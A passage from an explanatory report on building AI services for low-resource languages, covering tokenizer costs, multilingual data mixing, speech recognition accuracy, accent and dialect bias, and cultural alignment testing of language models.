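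Câmara suggests charging for a licence, installed capacity or each completed task. He founded a company that plans to charge this way. Under this pricing, the supplier would pay for the extra tokens, which protects customers but gives the supplier a reason to neglect expensive languages. Changing the pricing also wouldn't shorten the wait or fit more text in the context window.

A service can avoid much of the penalty by translating messages into English first, as Ulangizi does, but it then has to handle translation errors. Choosing a cheaper model may save more. GPT-5 mini uses the same tokenizer as GPT-4o, so its Odia ratio is still 5.01, but running Arimbur and colleagues' Odia support bot on it would cost about ₹47,300 a month. That is a sixth of what GPT-4o would cost for Odia, and less than GPT-4o would cost for English. Before switching, a team would need to check that the cheaper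 model's Odia answers are good enough.

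## Training one model to work in many languages

An efficient tokenizer reduces the computation needed to process Odia, but the model still has to learn the language. Most languages have too little text to teach a model much on their own, so developers train on many languages at once and rely on *cross-lingual transfer*, improvement in one language that comes from training on another. Transfer happens because the model uses the same internal numbers to process every language. A model trained on thousands of English pages about malaria can use some of what it learned when it writes about malaria in Hausa. Related languages also share words and grammar, which helps transfer between them.

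In *Mix, Don't Tune*, Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026) limited models to 200 million tokens of Arabic, to simulate a low-resource language, and trained some on the Arabic alone and others on a mix of Arabic and English. Adding English improved predictions of unseen Arabic as much as having two to three times as much Arabic text would have. On school science questions, the gain was equivalent to having 2 to 13 times as much Arabic text, and larger models gained the most. Without English, a tenfold increase in model size raised accuracy on these questions only from 29.7% to 31.1%, when guessing would score 25%. Adding English raised the largest model's accuracy by 6.3 points.

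That gain took more training, with about 97 billion tokens for the largest mixed model and 20 billion for the Arabic-only one. The researchers also machine-translated the science questions from an English test, and English web pages cover much of its material. English data would probably help less with a question about Moroccan inheritance customs.

### How often the model sees each language

If developers used text in proportion to what they had, a model would hardly ever see a rare language. The usual remedy is to raise each language's share of the data, p, to a power a, then divide by the total so that the shares add up to 1:

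share of training = p^a ÷ (the sum of p^a over all languages)

Suppose a collection of 100 billion tokens is 99% English and 1% Hausa. With a = 0.3, the figure for Hausa is 0.01^0.3 = 0.251 and the figure for English is 0.99^0.3 = 0.997. Hausa's share of training is then 0.251 ÷ 1.248, or about 20%. The table shows the effect of other values of a if training also runs for 100 billion tokens.

| a | Hausa's share of training | Times the model reads the Hausa text |
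|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 0.7 | 4% | 4 |
| 0.3 | 20% | 20 |
| 0 | 50% | 50 |

In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) tried different values of the sampling exponent on a model of 100 languages. Low values helped Swahili and Urdu, while high values helped English and French, and 0.3 gave the best overall result. They reported using 0.3 for their final model, XLM-R, but *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models* (2022) reports that the value was actually 0.7. In the Hausa example, Hausa would make up 20% of training at 0.3 and 4% at 0.7.

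Raising a rare language's share means repeating its text, and after enough repeats the model memorises the text and gets worse at predicting new text. According to *UniMax*, training on a trillion tokens with a = 0.3 would repeat the text of the rarest languages in mC4 more than 100 times. Repetition also makes the model more likely to reproduce private information, and it can harm performance in other languages. *UniMax* cites an experiment in which repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times harmed the model as much as halving its size. The paper's method limits the number of repeats, then divides the remaining training evenly among the languages that have enough text.

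Developers long treated about four passes through the same text as the practical limit for training, based on *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which studied models trained repeatedly on all their text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) found that the limit is much higher when only the text in the scarce language is repeated. In more than 2,000 training runs, models could reuse scarce text 15 to 20 times if they also kept receiving new English text. The main experiments used German as the scarce language, and those with French and Swahili gave similar results. All the models were small, with at most 805 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and the limit was lower for larger ones.

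Each repeat is still worth less than the one before. The researchers estimate the value of repeated text as

equivalent fresh text = U × (1 + c × (1 − e^(−(r − 1) ÷ c)))

where U is the amount of distinct text, r is the number of readings, and c is a constant fitted to the results. If c were 10, 20 readings would be worth 9.5 times the original text, and no number of readings would be worth more than 11 times.

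A team can also reduce repetition by filtering less strictly. In an experiment with English web pages, Sedova and colleagues got better results by training on the top 10% of pages by quality than by training repeatedly on the top 1%. A team with little text should therefore hesitate to discard clumsily written pages if they are in the right language.

### Competition for space in the model

Adding languages can also lower a model's accuracy, because they share a fixed number of parameters. When Conneau and colleagues trained on 100 languages instead of 7, accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another fell from 71.8% to 67.7%. They called this the *curse of multilinguality*. Enlarging the model made up for the loss at 30 languages but not at 100.

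Later research suggests that the curse is fairly mild. For *ATLAS*, a project by Google and several universities, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran 774 training experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters. They measured *loss*, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better, and fitted this formula:

loss = L + A × K^0.11 ÷ N^α + B × K^(−0.04) ÷ D^β

K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens per language, and the other letters are constants. The exponent of 0.11 reflects competition, since adding languages raises the loss unless the model grows. The exponent of −0.04 reflects transfer, since each language needs slightly less text of its own as the number of languages increases.

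According to *ATLAS*, Google's summary of the work (Longpre and Ebrahimi, 2026), doubling the number of languages without reducing performance in any of them takes 1.18 times as many parameters and 1.66 times as much text in total, or 17% less text per language. Quadrupling the number takes 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text. The computing needed for training depends on both parameters and text, so it rises almost in proportion to the number of languages, by a factor of 1.96 for doubling and 3.84 for quadrupling.

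These figures assume equal amounts of unrepeated text in every language. If a developer has 100 billion tokens in each of 50 languages and wants to add 50 more, each new language would need 83 billion tokens. *AfriqueLLM* (2026), a project that adapts existing models to African languages, had only about 500 million in Hausa. For most languages that still lack support, the shortage of text is a much bigger obstacle than model size.

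Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, found no significant curse of multilinguality. They kept English at 40% of the training text for a 3-billion-parameter model and increased the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When those languages appeared in their natural proportions, English loss was the same at 400 as at 25. When *a* was set to about 0.3, English loss rose slightly, from 2.675 to 2.707, which they attribute to noisy text in the smallest languages. But in natural proportions, the smallest languages get so little training that they can hardly interfere with English. The experiment shows that adding many languages does little harm to English, but not whether the model is useful in the last 200 languages added.

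### Which languages help each other

To measure transfer between two languages, Longpre and colleagues compared a model trained on 42 billion tokens of one language with a model trained on equal amounts of both. They counted how many tokens the mixed model needed to predict the first language equally well:

transfer score = 2 − (tokens the mixed model needed ÷ 42 billion)

If it needed 84 billion, half of them in the first language, then the second language neither helped nor hurt, and the score is 0. If it needed only 63 billion, the score is 0.5.

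English was among the five most helpful training partners for 19 of 30 languages, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. Close relatives also helped each other, such as Swedish and Norwegian, or Indonesian and Malay. Sharing a script mattered more than belonging to the same family. The average score was −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for other pairs, so the typical partner was slightly harmful. Often one language helped the other much more than the reverse, especially when the two were unrelated. The researchers measured only 80 of the 1,444 pairs and estimated the rest, so a team should test a promising pair before relying on it.

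Training on both English and a related language can help a model learn smaller languages. Foroutan and colleagues tried English, Russian and a mixture of both as the main language alongside smaller Slavic ones. English and Russian helped about equally until the main language made up more than half of the training text, after which Russian helped slightly more. The mixture worked best. By analogy, a team working on Chichewa might try English with Swahili, which is also a Bantu language.

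### What post-training does to other languages

Post-training relies mostly on examples in English and a few other dominant languages. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) measures how post-training affects models' grammar in 101 languages. The researchers tested models from six families before and after post-training. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "many details remain" and "many details remains", and checked whether the model gave the grammatical one a higher probability. The table gives the average accuracy of the largest model in each family. The last column, calculated from those averages, gives the share of accuracy above chance (50%) that was lost after post-training.

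| Text available on the web | Languages | Before | After | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion tokens | 7 | 97.9% | 94.5% | 7% |
| 1–100 billion | 38 | 93.9% | 89.9% | 9% |
| 10 million–1 billion | 20 | 83.2% | 79.0% | 13% |
| Under 10 million | 36 | 65.3% | 62.5% | 18% |

Chen and Jumelet conclude that post-training harms low-resource languages most. The bottom group lost the fewest percentage points, but it had few to lose. A comparison of individual sentences supports their conclusion. Among sentences the original models got right with equal confidence, the odds of an error after post-training were 2.3 to 4.3 times as high in the bottom group as in the top one.

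English examples are a plausible cause, but the study can't establish this because the developers don't disclose how they post-trained their models. The loss of accuracy also varied widely between models, so heavy losses are avoidable. TinyAya, a small model from the Canadian company Cohere, lost 1.4% of its above-chance accuracy, while Google's Gemma 4 lost 30.9%.

The study also tested whether post-trained models can express what they have learned. When asked which of two sentences was correct, the models chose the right one 69.6% of the time on average, but they assigned it the higher probability 78.3% of the time. Llama 3 scored 79.2% by probability and 57.3% when asked, while Gemma 4 did better when asked. The gap appeared mainly in languages with plenty of text. In the bottom group, the models' probabilities reflected little knowledge that their answers lacked.

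Naming the language recovered some of the lost accuracy. Putting "The following is a sentence in [language]" before each sentence raised the average from 78.3% to 80.1%, and writing the cue in the language itself raised it to 80.6%. Most of the average gain therefore came from naming the language, though low-resource languages benefited more from a cue in their own language. A service can easily try both cues in its instructions to the model. The evidence is narrow, however, because the test covers only agreement between subjects and verbs or participles, and the researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning.

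### Adapting a model or starting from scratch

A team that wants a better model for its region can use a global model that includes the region's languages, train an existing model further on them, or train a new one from scratch.

In 2025, Swiss universities released Apertus, a global model with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, and around 40% of the text was not in English. Many of those languages probably contributed very little, because much of the non-English text came from FineWeb2, which has 100 documents or fewer for about a third of its combinations of language and script.

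Training an existing model further is much cheaper than training one from scratch because the model already has general knowledge. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, trained its first SEA-LION models for Southeast Asia from scratch in 2023, then switched to adapting models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. For one version, it trained Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on about 200 billion more tokens in 11 languages. *AfriqueLLM* used about 1.07 billion tokens per language, which meant training on its Hausa text up to three times and its Zulu text up to four. It also included English, French, Portuguese and Arabic. Continuing to train on earlier languages matters because, as Foroutan and colleagues observed, models get worse at them when new languages are added, and recover only as training on all the languages continues.

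India's Sarvam moved in the opposite direction. It built Sarvam M on a model from the French company Mistral, then trained Sarvam 30B and 105B from scratch, using computing power from the Indian government's AI programme. Sarvam trained the larger model on 12 trillion tokens, including text in 10 major Indian languages, daily.dev reports. That is 60 times as much text as AI Singapore used to adapt Gemma 2. On an index of general ability from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, Sarvam M scored 8 and Sarvam 105B scored 18. This doesn't show that starting from scratch works better, because Sarvam 105B is also newer and has over four times as many parameters. The index also consists of English tests, so it is weak evidence of how well the models handle Hindi or Odia. Sarvam released an upgrade in November 2026. *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports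 that, in the company's own tests, the upgrade performed about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a Google model that costs more than five times as much.

Vambo AI, a South African start-up, took the same approach on a far smaller budget. Its MORENA model has 1.5 billion parameters and covers 12 African languages plus English and French, according to allAfrica's *South Africa's Vambo Ai Launches Model for African Languages* (2026). The 12 include Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda and Nigerian Pidgin (Udinmwen, *A homegrown African AI model is beating bigger rivals*, 2026).

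*非洲本土AI模型MORENA問世 擊敗科技巨頭展現成本效益* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language report based on that article, puts the cost of computing at about $40,000, less than the lowest estimate for 500 hours of recorded speech. MORENA predicted African text better than all 25 other models tested, including much larger ones from Google and Meta. It also beat Lugha-Llama, an 8-billion-parameter model adapted to African languages, in 8 of the 12, a strong result for a model a fifth of the size. But a service needs more than text prediction, and a model this small can hold far fewer facts about medicine or law than a large one.

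*ATLAS* offers a rule for choosing between adapting a model and training one from scratch. For models with 2 billion parameters, adapting a multilingual model worked better until training reached 144 billion to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language, and starting from scratch worked better after that. Even if a team could reuse its text 20 times, it would need about 7 billion distinct tokens to reach the lower figure, 14 times what *AfriqueLLM* had in Hausa. So adapting a model is nearly always the better choice for a single low-resource language. Starting from scratch makes more sense for a group of languages, as with MORENA, or when a team needs its own tokenizer, a model small enough to run offline, or control over the training data.

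### Translating into English and back

A team can also leave the model unchanged and have it translate each question into English, answer in English, and translate the answer back. *Left Behind* (Beibitkhan, 2026) tested this on eight models with 50 questions in Kazakh and Mongolian. Average scores rose only from 76.9% to 77.2% in Kazakh and from 74.0% to 74.6% in Mongolian, while the models scored 90.7% on the same questions in English.

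The models differed in ways the averages don't show. Five models trained mainly on English, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 (both since superseded), did about a point worse when they went through English. The Chinese models Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3.2 did better, by 2.2 points in Kazakh and 4.3 in Mongolian. The test had only 50 questions, so each counts for 2 points of a model's score, and the Kazakh gain is roughly one more correct answer per model. A single researcher ran the study, and another language model did most of the grading.

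One weak model, Aya Expanse, also accounts for much of the gap between languages. It scored 15.7% in Kazakh, often because it replied in Kyrgyz, and 4.7% in Mongolian. Without it, the average gap between English and Kazakh shrinks from 13.8 points to 6.3, and the gap between English and Mongolian from 16.7 to 8.0.

The experiment used the same model for translating and answering, so a model with poor Kazakh could misread the question and then mistranslate the answer. A separate translation program might do better, but it can also make mistakes, as when "mushrooms" became "mosquitoes" in a Hindi translation. On this evidence, translating through English is worth testing when a model answers much better in English than in the user's language, but is unlikely to help when it already answers well in both. Some critics go further and argue that translation makes local-language models unnecessary.

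### Translated and synthetic training text

Developers can also use translation to produce training text before a service launches. They machine-translate English text or examples of instructions and replies, or ask a model to write new examples in the target language. Text that a model writes is called *synthetic*, and many developers use the term for machine translations too.

Training on translated examples can improve a model. Conneau and colleagues trained XLM-R to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With examples only in English, it averaged 80.9% across 15 languages. When they added machine translations of those examples into the other 14 languages, it reached 83.6%. But the test sentences were also translated from English, so the score may partly reflect familiarity with translated language. *UniMax* prefers tests whose questions native speakers wrote from scratch, partly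 for this reason.

Text translated from English tends to keep English word order, literal versions of English idioms and English subject matter, a style linguists call *translationese*. A model trained on a lot of it may write grammatical but unnatural Swahili, and may learn about topics of little use to most Swahili speakers, such as how to file an American tax return. Having a model write text directly in the language avoids some of these problems, but the model must already know the language well. GPT-4o's supposed Kanuri was really Hausa, so training on it would have taught the next model the wrong language.

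Synthetic text is safest when it fills specific gaps in a collection that people mostly wrote. In *AfriqueLLM*, it made up only about 1% of the text for each African language. Translation suits arithmetic problems and science exercises, where the content is much the same everywhere and a checker can confirm the answer. Money for native writers is better spent on examples of conversation, advice and polite refusal, because a model copies the phrasing as well as the content. Labelling synthetic text lets a team remove it and retrain if speakers complain that the model sounds foreign.

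## Speech, dialects and mixed languages

A model that writes natural Hausa is of little use to someone who can't read it. Voice helps these people, as well as those who read well only in a language they learned at school. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025), a paper on automatic speech recognition (ASR), points out that many of the world's smaller languages are mainly oral, with little written material and often no agreed spelling. Their speakers can ask a question aloud even if they have no settled way to type it.

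### How errors add up

Like Ulangizi, most voice services chain a speech recogniser and a language model, then use a speech synthesiser to read the answer aloud. Suppose that the recogniser keeps the meaning of 85% of questions, the model answers 90% of those correctly, and callers understand 95% of the spoken answers. The share of callers who get a correct answer they can understand is

0.85 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.73

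More than a quarter of callers get nothing useful, although no step fails more than 15% of the time. The calculation assumes that failures occur at random, which is unlikely. Someone with a strong regional accent probably uses regional words too, so the same people may have trouble at every step. As a simple safeguard, the service can repeat the question aloud ("You're asking about worms in your maize?") and let the caller correct it.

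Speech recognisers and synthesisers need different recordings. *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's collection of African speech, which includes recordings of 5,021 people in everyday surroundings to train recognisers, because these have to handle all kinds of voices and background noise. For synthesisers, which need only a few clear voices, 103 people read scripts in a studio, producing about 16 hours of audio per language.

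### Counting a recogniser's mistakes

Word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number spoken, counts every mistake equally. Suppose a farmer says "my maize has worms in the leaves" and the recogniser writes "my maze has worms in leaves now". It has substituted "maze", deleted "the" and inserted "now", so the rate is

(1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 7 = 43%

Only "maze" is likely to spoil the answer.

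Word error rate makes mistakes look worse in languages that can express a lot in one word, as with Chichewa verbs. *Language Complexity and Speech Recognition Accuracy* (2024) gives the example of a word in Tatar, a language of Russia, that takes seven words to translate into English. One mistake therefore gives an error rate of 100% in Tatar and 14% in English.

Splitting a long word counts as even more errors. In *WaxalNet*, Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues (2026) tested recognisers on the WAXAL recordings and found one that transcribed the Acholi word *kacato* as *ka cato*. That counts as two errors, a substitution and an insertion, although every letter is right.

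Character error rate applies the same formula to characters, so the extra space in *ka cato* is one error in six. *Advocating Character Error Rate for Multilingual ASR Evaluation* (2024) recommends using it instead of word error rate, or alongside it. But character error rates aren't comparable between scripts either. In the Ge'ez script, which Amharic uses, each character stands for a consonant and a vowel, so words have few characters and each mistake raises the rate more. With Olufemi and colleagues' most accurate type of model, the character error rate was 0.41 times the word error rate in Amharic but 0.17 times in Shona. If the Shona ratio held at other levels of accuracy, a character error rate of 10% would correspond to a word error rate of about 59%.

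Character error rate also treats all characters alike. *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages* (2026) warns that the metric can't isolate errors in tone, the pitch that distinguishes words in many African languages.

People who run a service need to know whether its transcripts preserve the speaker's meaning. Diack and colleagues had a language model score this, and its scores correlated at 0.71 with native speakers' scores. That is good enough to use the model to flag bad transcripts for a person to check, but not to replace the person.

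### What the widest systems can do

Meta's Omnilingual ASR, released in November 2025, covers more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no speech recogniser had covered before. Keren and colleagues grouped the languages by how many hours of transcribed speech the system was trained on for each one.

| Transcribed speech | Languages | Share with a character error rate below 10% |
|---|---|---|
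| Over 50 hours | 249 | 95% |
| 10–50 hours | 881 | 95% |
| Under 10 hours | 546 | 36% |

The average character error rate was 3.1% in the top group and 18.0% in the bottom one. Ten hours looks like a turning point, which is encouraging because ten hours of recordings would cost little more than $1,000 at DeRenzi and colleagues' prices. But the Shona example shows that a 10% character error rate can leave a transcript barely usable. Much of the test material is also read aloud, often from religious texts, and read speech is easier to recognise than conversation.

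The WAXAL recordings are a harder test because people describe pictures in their own words. Olufemi and colleagues tested Omnilingual's largest model on 19 African languages, all of which were in its training data. Its word error rate averaged 52.3%, ranging from 21.8% in Malagasy to 85.2% in Wolaytta, an Ethiopian language. They then trained a smaller version further on between 25 and 190 hours of recordings from each language. The average fell to 31.5%, with 11.2% in Luganda and 69.2% in Ikposo, a language of Togo and Ghana. Diack and colleagues got a similar improvement from OpenAI's Whisper, whose average fell from 123% to 51%.

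Keren and colleagues also built a version that can attempt a new language from a few transcribed examples. With ten examples, its character error rate averaged 14.4% across 32 languages left out of its training. Olufemi and colleagues gave a model of this kind ten examples in each of seven languages, and its word error rate averaged 19.4 percentage points higher than that of models trained on recordings of each language. This accuracy may be enough to make an archive of folktales roughly searchable, but it is too low for medical advice.

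Further training can also make a model worse at languages left out of that training. When Olufemi and colleagues trained a model on 18 of the languages, its error rate in the one left out rose by 6 to 47 points. A team that adds a language should therefore retest the ones it already serves.

The most accurate speech recogniser can be too slow and need too much memory for a service that has to work offline on cheap equipment. On a single processor thread, Olufemi and colleagues' most accurate model used 10.5 GB of memory and took four to five times the length of a recording to process it. A simpler version makes more sense for such a service. Its average word error rate was 35.0% instead of 31.5%, but it ran four times faster than real time and used 3.2 GB.

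### Accents and dialects in speech

The best-known evidence of unequal recognition within one language comes from a 2020 study in which Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial speech recognisers on Black and white Americans. As Mojarad and Tang (2026) recount in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, error rates were roughly twice as high for the Black speakers, and the gap was as large on identical phrases.

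Speech recognisers have since been trained on far more speech, but the gap in error rates between accents has not reliably narrowed. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, ran 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of English recordings. In each set, they compared a mainstream American or southern British accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26, for Vietnamese English. It shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets.

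Picking the worst-recognised accent in each set exaggerates the gap for most speakers. Successive recognisers also came from different companies, so a worse result doesn't mean that any product declined, but a team that switches suppliers still risks a drop in accuracy for some users. From one recogniser to the next, the error rate rose by 65 points for English speakers whose first language is Nkore, a Ugandan language, but changed much less for mainstream American speakers. Developers can easily miss such a change. Only 12 of the 61 test results that Metzger and colleagues found in the recognisers' technical reports took any account of accents. A team can protect its users by keeping a few hours of their recordings, with permission, and testing every new recogniser on them before switching.

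Mojarad and Tang studied how two features of African American English contribute to recognition errors: leaving out "is" or "are", as in "She happy", and shortening a final group of consonants, so that "test" sounds like "tes". They ran five recognisers on 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers. Leaving out the verb raised the error rate of the whole utterance more, while shortened consonants mainly affected the word they were in. When both occurred, their effects added up but did not multiply. Larger or better-trained models made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the extra errors from these features. More training speech of the same kind may therefore not be enough, and developers should look for recordings that contain the features.

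Some of the measured effect may be harmless. If a recogniser turns "she happy" into "she is happy", the added word counts as an insertion error, but a chatbot could still respond correctly. In a court transcript, the same change would misquote a witness.

Recognition errors also affect how people feel and behave. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, found that errors left African American users feeling "othered". Many changed the way they spoke to be recognised. A company that checks accuracy only on recordings of its current users could therefore underestimate the problem, because some users have adapted their speech and others have stopped using the product.

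### Understanding dialect in writing

Language models also have trouble with dialects when no speech recogniser is involved. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, gives the clearest recent figures, from a Slovenian test called DIALECT-COPA. In this test, a model reads a description of a situation and chooses which of two sentences is the more likely cause or result. For example, given that a man's boots are wet, it must choose between his having crossed a stream and his having polished them. The test is available in standard Slovenian and in the dialect of Cerkno, a small town in the west of the country. Guessing would score 50%, so the last column, calculated from the other two, shows how much of each model's accuracy above 50% remained in the dialect version.

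| Model | Standard Slovenian | Cerkno dialect | Above-chance accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.8% | 88.6% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 | 87.0% | 53.6% | 10% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 90.0% | 53.2% | 8% |

Mistral Medium 3.1 did little better than random guessing, so Stanford HAI's description of several models as losing close to half their accuracy understates the failure. GPT-5 did far better, so a stronger model can solve much of the problem, and its successors may do better still. But these results cover only one dialect, which people rarely write. A team whose users write in a dialect should have speakers rewrite a sample of its own test questions in that dialect and compare the scores.

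Models also tend to revert to the standard language. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six models a text in African American English and found that all six assigned higher probability to standard English continuations. When the models had to choose a continuation, Phi-4 chose the standard one 59.9% of the time, but Gemma 3 chose the African American English one 63.4% of the time, so reverting isn't inevitable. The problem matters most in writing tools, which could make a user's writing more standard without permission.

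### Prejudice against dialect speakers

A model can understand a dialect well and still produce harsher judgements of the people who use it. Linguists have long studied this kind of prejudice in humans with the *matched-guise* technique, in which listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and rate the speakers. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted the technique for language models.

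They started with 2,019 tweets in African American English and a standard English translation of each. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". They put each version into a sentence such as "A person who says … tends to be", and recorded the probability that the model gave to adjectives such as "intelligent" or "lazy" as the next word. Nothing in the sentence mentioned race. A simple way to express the comparison is

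association = log (probability after the dialect version ÷ probability after the standard version)

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.2% after the dialect version and 0.1% after the standard one, the ratio is 2 and the association score is 0.69. A score of zero means the dialect made no difference. Because the two versions in each pair have the same meaning, any difference must come from the wording. Hofmann and colleagues also used tweets that weren't translations of each other. These tweets are more realistic, but differences in topic can affect the result. The two kinds of test gave similar results, and the figures below combine them.

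The study covered 12 versions of five models, the newest of which was GPT-4. When the researchers asked GPT-4 about African Americans directly, its strongest associations included "passionate" and "intelligent". When it saw only text in African American English, they included "suspicious" and "aggressive". In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. In murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second. These results show that the associations can affect decisions, but they don't show how large the effect would be in a real case, because no court works like this.

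Larger models understood the dialect better but showed more of this hidden prejudice. Training on human ratings made the models' direct statements about African Americans more positive but left the hidden associations largely unchanged. A company that tests only what its model says about named groups could therefore wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones give similar results. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 rate the same tweets on 12 traits. The dialect versions got worse ratings, and the difference grew when the models rated both versions together. This matters for hiring, where an employer might ask a model to rank applicants. Training a model to give both versions the same score reduced the bias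 on some traits when it rated tweets one at a time, but did so less consistently in side-by-side comparisons.

In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) found the same prejudice in every model they tested, across seven dialects including Bavarian. Naming the dialect made the bias worse, as it did in Kondapally and colleagues' test. Naming African Americans had the opposite effect on the models Hofmann and colleagues tested, probably because developers train models not to insult racial groups but have paid much less attention to dialects.

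African American English differs from standard American English in both its speakers' race and its social prestige, so either could explain the American results. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, separated the two by adding two varieties from Nigeria: Nigerian Pidgin, which many people look down on, and Nigerian Standard English, which educated people use in formal settings. Ten models judged the writers of 260 matched sentences as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. All ten associated both African American English and Pidgin with worse qualities than standard American English, and Pidgin did worst overall. Nigerian Standard English did better than standard American English when the models judged tenants, but worse as the relationship became more personal. Prestige therefore seems to matter separately from race or nationality. However,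 a language model wrote the Nigerian versions and only two native speakers checked them, so the Pidgin may be somewhat exaggerated.

The safest course is to keep a model from judging people by how they write. A housing service could use one program to extract the facts it needs from an application, such as income and moving date, and pass only those facts to whatever ranks the applicants. The extraction step might still misread a dialect, so the team should also test the whole service with pairs of applications that give the same facts in different dialects, and check that both get the same result.

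### Mixed languages and romanised typing

Many bilingual people mix languages within a sentence, which linguists call *code-switching*. In the Philippines, mixing Tagalog and English is common enough to have its own name, Taglish. Speech recognisers are often designed for recordings in one language. Keren and colleagues found that giving their recogniser a language label in advance largely stopped it writing in the wrong script, but one label can't describe a sentence that is half Tagalog and half English. Leaving out the label can also cause errors. When Olufemi and colleagues trained a version of Whisper on Luganda without one, it produced long runs of English for 124 of 638 test recordings.

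Designers can begin by collecting recordings of how people actually speak. The isiXhosa team that asked its speakers not to say numbers in English had a good cultural reason, but a recogniser trained only on such recordings may fail when a customer reads out a phone number in English. The service should also let people switch languages mid-conversation without choosing from a menu first. Tests on mixed text are starting to appear. Stanford HAI lists one for Taglish and another built from 5,000 Hausa YouTube comments, many of which include English.

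People also type languages such as Hindi and Arabic in Latin letters, which can change both token costs and accuracy. There is usually no standard spelling, so two people may spell the same word differently. Moroccans who write Darija this way use digits such as 3 and 7 for sounds that Latin letters lack. A service should accept either script and reply in the one the user chose. It should also keep the original message, because automatic conversion to the usual script can introduce mistakes that nobody can trace without it. TerjamaBench, a translation test with 850 entries, covers Darija in both Arabic and Latin script.

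### Atypical speech and sign languages

Speech recognisers learn mostly from fluent adults, so they tend to do worse with people who stammer or whose speech has changed after a stroke. Metzger and colleagues also cite studies that found higher error rates for children and old people. The gap can start with recruitment. For example, all 59 people who recorded Dholuo for Maseno University were under 60. Designers can recruit more widely, wait longer before treating a pause as the end of a question, and let users record some phrases so that the recogniser can adapt to their voice. They should also offer a way to use the service without speaking.

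Sign languages are full languages with their own grammars, not versions of the surrounding spoken languages. For many Deaf people, the written language is a second language, so captions alone may not serve them well. A system that recognises signing has to follow the hands, face and body at once. Its training videos show signers' faces, which makes their privacy hard to protect. Until such systems are reliable, a service can offer videos by Deaf signers for its most common answers and a live interpreter for everything else. It should ask Deaf users to test any animated signer before launch, because hearing developers can't tell whether the signing makes sense.

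## Representing cultures: values, knowledge and manners

A service can recognise every word of a user's dialect and still be wrong about her culture. It might base its answers on values that few people around her hold, be unable to describe the food at her sister's wedding, or answer a polite offer in a way she finds rude. *Cultural alignment* is how closely a model's answers match the values, knowledge or manners of a group of people. Researchers test these three separately because a model can do well on one and badly on another.

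### What people value

Tests of values use a map from social science. The World Values Survey and a matching European survey have asked people in more than 100 countries about their beliefs. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel made the map by comparing countries' answers to ten of the questions. The topics include happiness, trust in other people, the importance of God, national pride, and whether homosexuality and abortion can be justified.

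People who agree on one of these questions tend to agree on some of the others. A statistical method called principal component analysis finds such patterns and turns the ten answers into two scores. One runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, which stress tolerance and taking part in public life. The other runs from traditional to secular values. Each score is a weighted sum:

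score = (w₁ × z₁) + (w₂ × z₂) + … + (w₁₀ × z₁₀)

Here z is how far an answer lies from the survey average, in standard deviations, and w is the weight of that question. The average scores of a country's respondents determine its place on the map.

Researchers can put the same questions to a model and place it on the same map. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao and colleagues, 2023) introduced this test with five of OpenAI's GPT models. All five landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026).

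Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the test with five newer models that anyone can download. They measured the straight-line distance on the map between each model and each country:

distance = √((x of model − x of country)² + (y of model − y of country)²)

They first asked the questions without mentioning a country, then began each one with "You are a citizen of" and the country's name. Finally, they used software to write and test many versions of that instruction, and measured the best version on countries they hadn't used to choose it. The table shows the average distance from the countries' real positions.

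| Model | No country named | Country named | Instruction tuned by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
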